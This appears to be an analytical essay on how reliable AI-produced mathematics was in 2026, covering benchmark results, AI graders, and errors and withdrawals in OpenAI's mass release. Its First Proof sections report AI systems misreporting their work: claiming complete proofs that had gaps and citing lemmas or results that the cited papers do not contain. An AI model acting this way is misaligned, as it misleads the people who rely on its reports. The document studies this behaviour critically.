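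The invariant subspace problem is the question of whether every bounded operator on Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A subspace is invariant under an operator if the operator never moves a vector out of it. In a complex space of finite dimension two or more, every operator leaves some line invariant. In Hilbert space, the operator that turns (x₁, x₂, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …) leaves no line invariant, but the sequences that begin with 0 form a larger invariant subspace.

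Victor Lomonosov proved in 1973 that a large class of operators have a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without one in infinite-dimensional spaces that, unlike Hilbert space, have no notion of angle. In 2023 Enflo posted a paper claiming that every bounded operator on Hilbert space has such a subspace. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample written by Claude on 2 December 2026, and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. In Gasarch's first poll, the mathematician Béla Bollobás had guessed that P versus NP might not be much harder than the invariant subspace problem.

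### Expectation and outcome

The table adds VP ≠ VNP and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, since both also came out in 2026.

| Problem | What experts expected | Result | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication exponent | 2, some very firmly | 9/4 | An algorithm and a bound on all algorithms |
| Unit distance conjecture | True | False | A construction |
| Jacobian conjecture | Divided | False in dimension three and above | A construction |
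| Navier–Stokes | Divided | Solved | A Lean proof |
| Invariant subspaces in Hilbert space | Divided | Some operators have none | A construction |
| Riemann hypothesis | True, with a few doubters | True | A general proof |
| VP ≠ VNP | True | True | A general proof |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | True, as a working assumption | False | Faster algorithms |

None of these entries is based on a poll. In 2019, Paul Beame suggested that Gasarch ask about the Exponential Time Hypothesis in his next poll, because so much research depended on a stronger form of it. "Divided" means anything from an even split to a slight majority.

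Expectations about timing were no better. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at dinner the night before the news whether an AI proof was still several years away. An AI proof in October had already shown that every nontrivial zero lies within 3/8 of the critical line.

### Why false conjectures may be settled first

Experts had a clear expectation in five of the eight cases and were right in two of them. If they had been 90% sure each time, and the cases were independent, the chance of three or more misses would have been less than 1%. This would suggest that experts were badly overconfident if the five cases were a random sample of what they believe.

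Machines may be better at refuting conjectures than at proving them. Suppose experts are 90% sure of each of 100 famous conjectures, and exactly 90 are true, so the experts are perfectly calibrated. If AI systems can refute half of the false conjectures but prove only one in eighteen of the true ones, they will settle ten, five of them false. An observer who sees only the settled problems would conclude that experts are right half the time.

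Machines are well suited to finding constructions because a program can test each attempt. A Tildes forum discussion, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, includes the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture about network flows, which remained open for about 30 years until a mathematician posted a counterexample from ChatGPT. The mathematician had earlier spent many weeks trying both to prove and to disprove the conjecture.

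Jin and colleagues examined mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 whose authors disclosed a substantive use of AI. Those authors reported fully resolving 510 named open problems, 329 as true and 181, or about 35%, as false. If only 10% of all such conjectures are false, then false ones were about five times as likely to be settled as true ones. If 35% are false, then true and false ones were equally likely to be settled. The counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and nobody had predicted an answer to some of the problems.

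The matrix multiplication exponent ω is an exception to this pattern. If ω had been 2, a series of ever faster algorithms would have shown it, and others could have checked each one. Proving that ω is greater than 2 required a theorem about every possible algorithm. An advantage in finding counterexamples therefore cannot explain why this expectation failed, which makes it the most informative failed prediction in the table.

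Other selection effects remain. True conjectures with easy proofs are soon proved, so the old and famous ones are either hard to prove or false. Companies also report what their models solve. 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026) says that OpenAI's model received about 4,000 research questions, while the published collection contains 375 series of results. A commenter on Fortnow's post said that OpenAI chose Navier–Stokes because people were already close to solving it. If that is right, the choice of problems also depended on what experts thought was within reach.

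Better records of what experts predicted would help more than further anecdotes. In Gasarch's first poll, Stephen Fenner offered to bet $5,000 that P versus NP would stay open for 5 years and $200 that it would stay open for 40, but he named no odds, so we can't infer a probability even from these bets. If a hundred experts had each stated a probability that ω = 2 in 2020, we could now distinguish those who were nearly certain from those who only thought it likely. To measure how reliable experts are in general, someone would also have to choose the conjectures before knowing which ones AI could settle.

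## Experiments on how well people and AI judge proofs

Anyone who cannot fully follow a proof has to rely on someone else's verdict, which can be wrong. Education researchers have long tested how mathematicians judge short arguments. In 2026 mathematicians began similar tests of AI-written proofs, using expert referees who did not know which system had written each proof.

### How mathematicians judge short arguments

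Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, although the material was far below research level. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, which suggests that the disagreement came partly from different standards. Those who rejected the argument were also more confident than those who accepted it, which makes sense because people who reject a proof can usually point to a flaw, while those who accept it may have missed one.

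A single argument cannot show how often mathematicians disagree about what counts as a proof. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave five arguments to 94 mathematicians. The mathematicians were split over two arguments, one relying on a picture and the other on a computer, but largely agreed that the proofs using standard methods were valid. They also knew that colleagues might judge the two unusual arguments differently.

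*On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2009) reports that both mathematicians and successful undergraduates found a visual argument significantly more persuasive when text described the picture.

An author's name can have a similar effect. *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, by Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, reports three experiments comparing people's ratings of anonymous arguments with their ratings of arguments linked to an expert mathematician. In some situations, both students and researchers found an argument more persuasive with the expert's name. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that the name matters only when readers already have some doubt about the argument.

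Some of this effect is reasonable. Suppose 90% of an expert's arguments are correct, compared with 60% of an unknown author's, and a reader catches 80% of faulty arguments and never rejects a correct one. An argument the reader accepts is then correct with probability 0.98 if the expert wrote it and 0.88 if the unknown author did. If the reader caught every faulty argument, the author's name would make no difference.

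Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that examples or authority, not only proofs, sometimes give a mathematician a high level of conviction, and that reading a proof sometimes leaves doubts. In *How persuaded are you?*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2008) identified at least five ways to understand a request to rate persuasiveness, so two people can give different ratings without disagreeing about the mathematics.

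### First Proof

The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published, so no system can look them up. It began in February 2026 with the ten problems in *First Proof* (2026). Anyone could work on them for a week with any AI system. The organizers did not grade the results or check how much human help the systems received.

For the second batch, the organizers ran four systems themselves, for up to 24 hours and with no human help. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times and check or combine the results. ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University) and Moonshot (UCLA) relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, while Momus (Princeton) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

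*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports how 30 experts refereed the 39 solutions. Two or three experts read each solution and judged it essentially flawless, asked for minor or major revisions, or rejected it. When a solution had a mathematical gap, they could ask for minor revisions only if they were confident that a competent mathematician could fix the gap without anyone reviewing the correction. Seventeen solutions passed as essentially flawless or in need of minor revisions, three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19.

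The third batch, in October 2026, introduced a penalty for wrong proofs. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a blank or an admitted partial result received 0. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

| Batch | System | Problems solved out of ten |
|---|---|---|
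| June 2026 | ProofCouncil | 6 |
| June 2026 | Moonshot | 5 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June 2026 | Momus | 1 |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil | 9 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| October 2026 | MerLean | 4 |
| October 2026 | Siege | 3 |
| October 2026 | Humanize | 0 |

Technical faults affected two of the June results. ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem, and at least four of Momus's calls showed signs of corruption. For the October entries, First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and MerLean used GPT-6 Astra among other models, Anthropic's Siege used Claude Opus 5.5, and Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

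*First Proof* (2026) reports that at least one system solved each of the ten October problems. GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for the whole set, while ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and solved two more problems. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in June. On the nine problems that both the ProofCouncil harness and GPT-5.5 Pro alone completed, the harness solved six at about $350 each, and GPT-5.5 Pro solved four at about $12 each.

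*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches into a single success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The results also do not give a success rate for typical research problems. Every problem had a short known proof, of at most 8 pages in June and 12 in October, which probably made the set easier than average. But the organizers made the June batch harder by choosing problems that several slightly weaker models had failed to solve.

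### What the systems claimed and what referees found

OpenAI ran an internal model on the first batch, with limited human supervision, and published all ten attempts on 14 February. Six days later, it said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had at first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct too, but changed its mind after seeing the organizers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. Some of the published proofs had been chosen from several attempts using human judgement.

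Another system, Aletheia, released no solution for four of the first-batch problems. In *RMA* (2026), at least three experts per problem later assessed first-batch solutions without knowing which system had produced them. *RMA* counts Aletheia's missing solutions as failures only when it compares how many problems each system solved. A system that withholds its doubtful proofs may solve fewer problems, but readers can rely more on the proofs it releases.

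In the second batch, only five of the 19 rejected solutions included a clear statement that the proof was incomplete, and one of those then continued as if it had a full proof. GPT-5.5 Pro's prompt included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved," and the editors mention no such statement in their summaries of its five failed solutions. ProofCouncil and Moonshot, which relied mainly on the same model, each produced one, so the prompt may have discouraged such statements.

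In one of its failures, GPT-5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof that a process described by an equation with random noise has at most one invariant distribution. An invariant distribution is one that stays the same over time. But the proof used a theorem about almost all starting points as if it covered every starting point, and that difference was the main difficulty of the problem. The editors noted that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

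In another problem, stated in terms of voting, several people hold shares of a vote that add up to 1, and each independently votes yes with probability p. The task is to find every p for which the total "yes" share is at least p with probability at least p, however the shares are divided. The value p = 0.4 fails because, with three equal shares, at least two people must vote yes, and the probability of that is only 0.352.

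For values up to 1/3, Moonshot and GPT-5.5 Pro each relied on two lemmas that they attributed to published papers. The papers do not appear to contain those lemmas, and the referees found a counterexample to one of Moonshot's. ProofCouncil proved the property only for 1/k, and for 2/k with k at least 6, and gave counterexamples for the values above 1/3 other than 1/2 and 1. The referees passed this partial answer and considered part of it new. The human solution was also partial and proved the property only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

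GPT-5.5 Pro also claimed to prove a theorem in geometry by quoting an essentially equivalent result from an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such result. Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI solutions generally work through routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. So the amount of detail in an AI-written proof is a poor guide to whether it is correct, unless the reader knows which steps are hard.

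By October, First Proof's scoring gave systems a reason to hold back doubtful proofs. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting is better than leaving a blank only when the proof is more than 50% likely to be correct. Siege declined five of the ten problems, and three of its five submissions were correct. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten. In this small sample, Siege was more cautious, but the proofs it submitted were no more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's.

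### Right answers with wrong arguments

Four problems in the second batch required a choice between two answers. Readers can use the referees' reports to compare how often the systems favoured the correct answer with how often they proved it.

| Problem | Correct answer | Solutions that favoured it | Solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computability: does a certain structure exist? | Yes | 3 of 4 | 3 |
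| Random equation: is there at most one invariant distribution? | Yes | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Topology: is a certain space always contractible? | No | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| Matroids: does a certain symmetry extend? | Yes | 3 of 4 | 0 |

Of the 16 solutions, 14 favoured the correct answer, but only eight passed. A benchmark that graded only the yes-or-no answers would have given the systems 88% instead of 50%. Scores on such a benchmark are also weak evidence of ability, since random guessing would get half the answers right.

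Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who wrote the matroid problem, had forecast that an advanced AI system would have a 60–70% chance of seeing that the answer was yes and constructing the required map, and a 40–50% chance of clearly and correctly verifying that the map works. None of the four systems produced an acceptable proof. This would not be surprising if the forecast was right, especially since three of the systems relied on closely related models.

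Longer answers are harder to guess, so a correct result from a long calculation is better evidence of sound reasoning than a correct yes or no. Two errors can still cancel, however. If the answer key contains an error, a grader who relies on it will mark a correct result as wrong.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports a test of its own system, Ansatz, on the October problems. A language model compared the system's results with the published answers, which can be done without checking any reasoning. The paper states that these grades are not reviews of the proofs, so they should not be compared with ProofCouncil's nine out of ten.

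AI systems sometimes try to prove false statements, as Momus did on both the computability problem and the matroid problem. People do too. The mathematicians who wrote the topology problem spent two or three hours trying to prove a property before they found a counterexample, whereas all four AI systems gave a valid counterexample. First Proof did not test the hardest case, in which the prompt tells the system to prove a false statement. Every statement that the June problems explicitly asked systems to prove was true.

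### Conjectures chosen at random

First Proof's organizers chose its problems, and companies choose which successes to announce. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, observes that most public evidence about AI's mathematical ability leaves out failures and often the number of attempts. OpenAI's collection of manuscripts, for example, covers only some of the questions its model received. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, by Jenne, Brown and colleagues, avoids this problem by fixing the list of conjectures before any model tries them.

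The team collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers, mostly posted since February 2026, and used AI models to remove those that were not really open, which left 1,924. They drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried those left unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained.

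| Model | Conjectures attempted | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 200 | 70 | 55 |

The models proposed an answer to 125 of the 200 conjectures, at a median cost of less than $2 per attempt. If all the counterexamples were valid, at least 35% of the conjectures would be false as written. But no experts checked them. The team had a fresh copy of the same model review each answer, and it accepted 84%. Jenne and colleagues warn against treating these figures as rates of solved problems.

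Many of the counterexamples seem to rely on careless wording. One used a graph with a single point, and another used the trivial group, which has only one element. The people who posed those conjectures may have meant to exclude such cases without saying so. Of the first two models' counterexamples that passed review, an AI classifier judged about 60% to be standard examples that a specialist would try first. A conjecture can be false as printed but true as its author meant it, so the share of false conjectures depends on which version one counts.

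Nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that a later paper had already settled, though three of the nine proofs included an independent argument. Recent conjectures can also be easier than old ones, because an author may state a conjecture that nobody has seriously tried to prove.

The unresolved attempts from GPT-6 Astra Pro contained a median of eight statements with proofs, and Jenne and colleagues write that the attempts gave the impression of having almost reached a solution. But neither an attempt's length nor the number of statements it proved predicted whether the next model would succeed. In one case, GPT-6 Astra Pro reported that a central inequality in the previous attempt was false.

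AI systems had a much lower success rate when the problems were harder and the checking was stricter. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems on 68 open problems, which Bloom had selected for interest and difficulty from 652 on a website of Paul Erdős's problems. Each system had a budget of $300 per problem and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Both the choice of problems and the demand for a formal proof lowered the score, so comparing the 3% with the 125 proposed answers does not show how many of those answers are wrong.

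### AI systems as graders

Thirty experts had to meet in person to grade one batch of First Proof, so there is a strong incentive to let AI systems do the grading. A grader can err by accepting a wrong proof (false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (false rejection). To measure how often each error occurs, researchers need proofs that they already know to be correct or wrong.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used First Proof's referee reports to build a test for AI graders. It took solutions from the second batch on which the referees agreed, leaving out one system whose proofs contained many errors. The test has 16 proofs, of which three are correct and the rest contain 24 known errors in total. The researchers blocked GitHub and the First Proof website so that the graders could not look up the referees' verdicts.

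This test is better suited to measuring false acceptance than false rejection, because only 3 of its 16 proofs are correct. A grader that rejected everything would give the right verdict on the other 13. Even a grader that accepted all three correct proofs could have a high rate of false rejection, since one that wrongly rejects half of all correct proofs would still accept all three one time in eight. The researchers also kept only the cases on which referees agreed, which removed those that people found hardest to judge.

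For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 people with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs to provide a standard for testing AI graders. Where possible, two of them graded the solutions to each problem, and a third settled disagreements. They scored proofs from 0 to 1, giving 0.25 for a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 for an oversight in the writing.

A grader can also reject a faulty proof for the wrong reason. *FaithSieve* (2026) therefore tests whether AI graders can find the first wrong step, using 350 olympiad-style problems and 200 university-level ones. Experts marked the first error in each faulty proof. The proofs came from GPT-4o, a much older model, whose mistakes may be easier to find than those in current research proofs.

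A test on one of Aletheia's first-batch proofs, which contained a well-hidden fatal error, shows why a checker's reason for rejecting a proof matters. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that a checker based on GPT-5.4 rejected the proof in nine of ten runs and accepted the faulty step in the other. The proof also relied on a convention that specialists accept but that is not true in general. An AI checker could easily object to the convention, miss the real error and still reach the correct verdict. The same objection would make it reject a valid proof that used the convention. Ten runs on a single proof are also weak evidence of how often the checker would accept other faulty proofs.

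Error rates also depend on the standard of proof. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses two standards. For olympiad solutions, a missing nontrivial argument is a substantial error even if the final answer is right. For First Proof problems, such a gap is minor if the solution states the missing claim and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason the route fails. This is more lenient than the rule First Proof's own referees followed. They asked for major revisions to a GPT-5.5 Pro solution with a coherent strategy because it did not prove its central lemmas. Accepting that solution could therefore count as an error under the referees' rule but not under the paper's.

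Using several graders helps only if they provide separate judgements. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed to have solved a problem, but its answer contradicted a known impossibility result. Three AI graders appeared to reject the proof unanimously. Two had found mathematical faults, but the third had returned a technical error, which the software recorded as a rejection. The verdict was right, but it rested on two judgements instead of three. The same technical error would have counted as a vote against a correct proof.

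When correct proofs are rare, most of the proofs that even a fairly accurate grader accepts can be faulty. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of faulty proofs and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 44% of the proofs are correct, as in First Proof's second batch, about 87% of those it accepts will be correct. If only 3% are correct, that figure falls to about 22%.

Repeated attempts make this worse. If a system writes 20 faulty proofs of the same statement, and the grader's errors are independent, the grader has an 88% chance of accepting at least one. A reader who sees only the accepted proof needs to know how many others the grader rejected.

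## Errors in AI-written mathematics after release

After an ordinary release, readers choose which proofs to check, whereas experts in a grading experiment read every one. The number of errors reported after a release therefore depends on how much readers check as well as on how many errors there are. OpenAI's collection of October 2026 is the largest example, and its error count is easy to misread.

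### The release of 6 October 2026

OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, covering 372 groups of related problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so about 9% of them led to a published result. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which are often easier to check than general proofs.

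The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company included Lean proofs for many of the results and promised to add more. Within a few days, Lean proofs covered about 42% of the collection. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

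The number of problems attempted affects how many false results to expect. Suppose every problem the model failed to solve ended in one faulty proof, and OpenAI's checks wrongly accepted 2% of those. About 74 of the 372 published results (20%) would then be wrong. If the checks accepted only 0.5%, about 18 (5%) would be. The true rates are unknown, and the model may have given up on many problems without writing a proof. Leech and colleagues add that only ten of the results came with a summary of the model's attempts, so readers cannot tell how many proofs failed before the published one for the others.

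### One sign error and three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry less than 24 hours after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The wrong sign made a count nonzero when it had to be zero, much as changing one sign turns 3 − 3 into 3 + 3.

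One of the withdrawn manuscripts concerned Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties, which are higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. The Hodge conjecture predicts that these classes come from shapes defined by polynomial equations. Human mathematicians have also made fatal mistakes on this subject. Terasoma announced a related result in *Algebraicity of cyclotomic Weil Hodge cycles* (2002) and withdrew it ten days later.

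Withdrawing a proof does not refute the statement it was meant to prove. Readers should be as confident in the statement as they would have been without the proof.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), the changes included repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and one updated citation. A spokesperson told the outlet that OpenAI withdraws a paper when it cannot repair the error, and that such revisions are normal. Leech and colleagues agree that repairs on this scale are normal for frontier research.

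The formalized results also had faults, but these were in what OpenAI chose to formalize, not in the steps of proofs that Lean accepted. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that a handful of the Lean statements had technical problems, which were easy to fix. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, told the magazine that some formalizations appeared to prove less than the papers claimed, though Commelin had not confirmed this firsthand.

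### What three out of 722 can show

Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is 0.4%. Adding the 14 revisions gives 17 manuscripts, or 2.4%. Both figures are lower bounds, because they count only what OpenAI and its readers had noticed within about a day. To estimate an error rate from the withdrawals, we would need to know what share of the fatally flawed manuscripts had been found by then.

| Share of fatally flawed manuscripts found in the first day | Fatally flawed manuscripts in total | Share of the 722 |
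|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0.4% |
| 30% | 10 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 30 | 4% |
| 1% | 300 | 42% |

The first row is hardly believable, since nobody can read 722 research papers in a day. If about 42% of the papers have a Lean proof of what they claim, at most 58% can be wrong. The figures from the first day are therefore consistent with an error rate anywhere from 0.4% to 58%.

The risk also differs between manuscripts with and without a Lean proof. If 30 manuscripts are fatally flawed and all of them are among the roughly 419 without a Lean proof, the rate in that group is 7%. That figure is more relevant to a reader of one of those manuscripts than the 4% for the whole collection.

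Some papers may be left out of a count of errors, and so wrongly treated as sound, because they are too vague to refute. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that several papers in the field were so sketchy that Dafermos could not point to a specific flaw, and that in their current form they looked far from being proofs.

The number of reported errors also depends on whether specialists are willing and able to look for them. One topologist told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians lack the resources to correct the record. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of more than 800 mathematicians, called for a boycott of OpenAI. If many specialists stay away, readers will report fewer errors, and the collection will look more reliable than it is.

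*OpenAI disproves the unit distance conjecture* reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof of OpenAI's earlier counterexample, and a companion paper presented a version that people had digested and checked. Having nine mathematicians check each of the 372 groups would take more than 3,300 reviews. The careful checking of one famous result is therefore little evidence about whether hundreds of others are reliable.

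### Errors that are not independent

The three withdrawals came from a single mistake, so counting them as three separate discoveries overstates how much evidence there is about the model's error rate.

Other manuscripts in the release also depend on one another. One concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the release, neither of which had been confirmed when they wrote. A referee who checked only the 62 pages would therefore leave those two results unchecked. If each of the three papers has a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the whole argument has about a 73% chance of holding.

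A second example turned out well. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and four other papers in the release cite this result. An error in the proof might have undermined all five papers. But the paper came with a Lean proof, whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, leaving little room for a mismatch between the formal statement and the theorem in the paper. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November then established a stronger result.

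When papers rely on the same results, the average number of wrong papers does not change, but the actual number becomes much less predictable. Suppose 100 papers each have a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the number of wrong papers will almost always be between 1 and 10. If the only possible error is in a single lemma that all 100 papers use, there is a 95% chance that none is wrong and a 5% chance that all are.

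Papers written by the same model can contain the same error even if they do not cite one another, because a model that misuses a theorem once may do so again. AI systems that review the work can share the weakness. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript by Q. Tang about a conjecture posed by Joel Kamnitzer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, and Codex, another OpenAI system, reviewed it. A separate checking system called OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof.

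If each of those three reviews had an independent 70% chance of catching a fatal error, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. More likely, the reviews tended to miss the same things, or each had a much lower than 70% chance of catching such an error. We can't tell which from one manuscript, and the people who built OSVerify had reason to select cases in which it did well. Either way, three favourable reviews from related models may be little better evidence than one.

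### Checks of OpenAI's papers

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also reports the closest thing to an audit of OpenAI's mathematical papers. OSVerify examined eleven preprints in which OpenAI claimed progress on central problems, such as the Kakeya problem in four dimensions and unit distances in the plane, and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions all held after revision.

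If the October manuscripts are of similar quality, most of the 722 contain at least one nontrivial mistake, and the 17 changes made in the first day address only a small part of what careful readers will find. But the eleven preprints suggest that most such mistakes can be repaired. The evidence for this is limited because the sample is small. Even if 24% of OpenAI's main conclusions were beyond repair, a random sample of eleven would have about a 5% chance of containing none of them. The eleven were also not a random sample, since they concerned famous problems, where OpenAI had most reason to be careful before publishing.

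Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, studied 38 of the 372 groups to extract new lemmas and constructions that other mathematicians might reuse. Xie left their validity for later study and did not run any of the Lean code. A paper can therefore attract detailed commentary even if no one has checked its proof, so citations and discussion are poor evidence that a result is correct.

Some prominent results in the release, such as the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication, have since gained better support. Prominent results get the most checking, so their success is weak evidence that a little-known manuscript in the same collection is correct.

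### Correct answers that were not new

A year before the release, OpenAI had to retract a claim for a different reason. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Olson (2025) recounts in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had found answers that were already online, and that Weil deleted the post.

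The misunderstanding came from the word "open". Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports Bloom's explanation that the site marked a problem open when Bloom did not know a solution, which did not mean that nobody had solved it. A solution to an obscure problem is easy to miss because it may appear in an old paper under another name.

Checking the proof would not have exposed this mistake, because a proof published 40 years ago is still valid and Lean would accept it. A claim to have solved an open problem therefore needs two checks, one of the proof and one of the literature. Finding a forgotten solution is still useful, but it is evidence that a system can search well, not that it can produce new mathematics. Jenne and colleagues encountered the same problem in their random sample of recent conjectures.

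Quanta Magazine reports that in October 2026 Bloom announced a new structure for the website, meant to draw attention to why statements are true instead of treating the problems as a scoreboard.

### Errors in human mathematics

Mathematicians also publish mistakes, so an error rate for AI-written papers means little without a human rate for comparison. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team working with the *Annals*, one of the most selective journals in the field, translated theorem statements from 50 papers into Lean by hand and then had AI models look for errors. This work provides a partial figure for human error.

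In seven of the 50 papers, or 14%, the theorem was false as printed because the authors had left out an assumption. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and a specialist would probably supply them without noticing. In another 11 papers, the mistake was in the team's own translation, which people had already reviewed. The remaining 32 had no mathematically significant problem. Even if the 50 papers were a random sample, the true share of false statements could be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. The audit covered only the statements, so it gives no estimate of how many proofs were wrong.

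*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes a less formal check that did cover proofs. Over several months, Castillo-Ramirez had AI systems examine a few dozen published papers. The systems flagged a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five mistakes. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where the proof of a theorem misdescribed the kernels of certain maps. The absence of false alarms suggests that the systems' objections were reliable, but the check did not measure how many mistakes they missed.

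| Papers | What the check covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 722 OpenAI manuscripts | Whatever OpenAI and readers noticed in about a day | 3 withdrawn, 14 revised |
| 11 OpenAI preprints | Mistakes anywhere in the paper | Nontrivial mistakes in all 11, main conclusions survived |
| 50 papers from the *Annals* | Theorem statements | 7 false as printed, mostly for trivial reasons |
| A few dozen papers checked by Castillo-Ramirez | Mistakes anywhere in the paper | 5 with confirmed mistakes |

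The first and third rows don't show that OpenAI's manuscripts are more reliable than the *Annals*, because the 14% came from a deliberate search of every statement and the 2.4% came from one day of scattered reading. The kinds of error also differ. A missing assumption is comparable to the corrected statements among OpenAI's 14 revisions, but not to the sign error that invalidated three proofs.

The second and fourth rows are more alike, since in both an AI system looked for mistakes throughout a paper. They suggest that AI-written papers contain mistakes more often than human-written ones. But the OpenAI papers were new preprints on very hard problems, while the human papers had already passed peer review, and the two checks used different systems. A fair comparison would apply the same checker to random samples of both, matched for length and difficulty, and have experts sort the mistakes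 by severity without knowing who or what wrote each paper.

Comparing official corrections cannot replace such a study, because it would make human papers look better than they are. Castillo-Ramirez notes that mathematicians rarely correct the literature in public, and that specialists often pass on corrections only by word of mouth. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps a public log of its withdrawals and revisions.

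Errors in AI-written proofs can also be harder to find. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Scientific American (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*) that models cite a known result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Experienced referees often save time by trusting routine calculations and familiar citations and concentrating on the step that seems hardest. This works when authors are careful with the routine parts, but it can lead referees to miss both kinds of error Litt describes.

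Human errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. Kempe's faulty proof of the four colour theorem stood for 11 years before Heawood found the flaw, although it was short and concerned a famous problem. By early December 2026, mathematicians had had two months to read OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

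## What a computer-checked proof establishes

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean with no comments, and the only paper was a four-page note. Nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. The Lean and Mathlib communities still certified it the next day, because checking a formal proof does not require understanding it.

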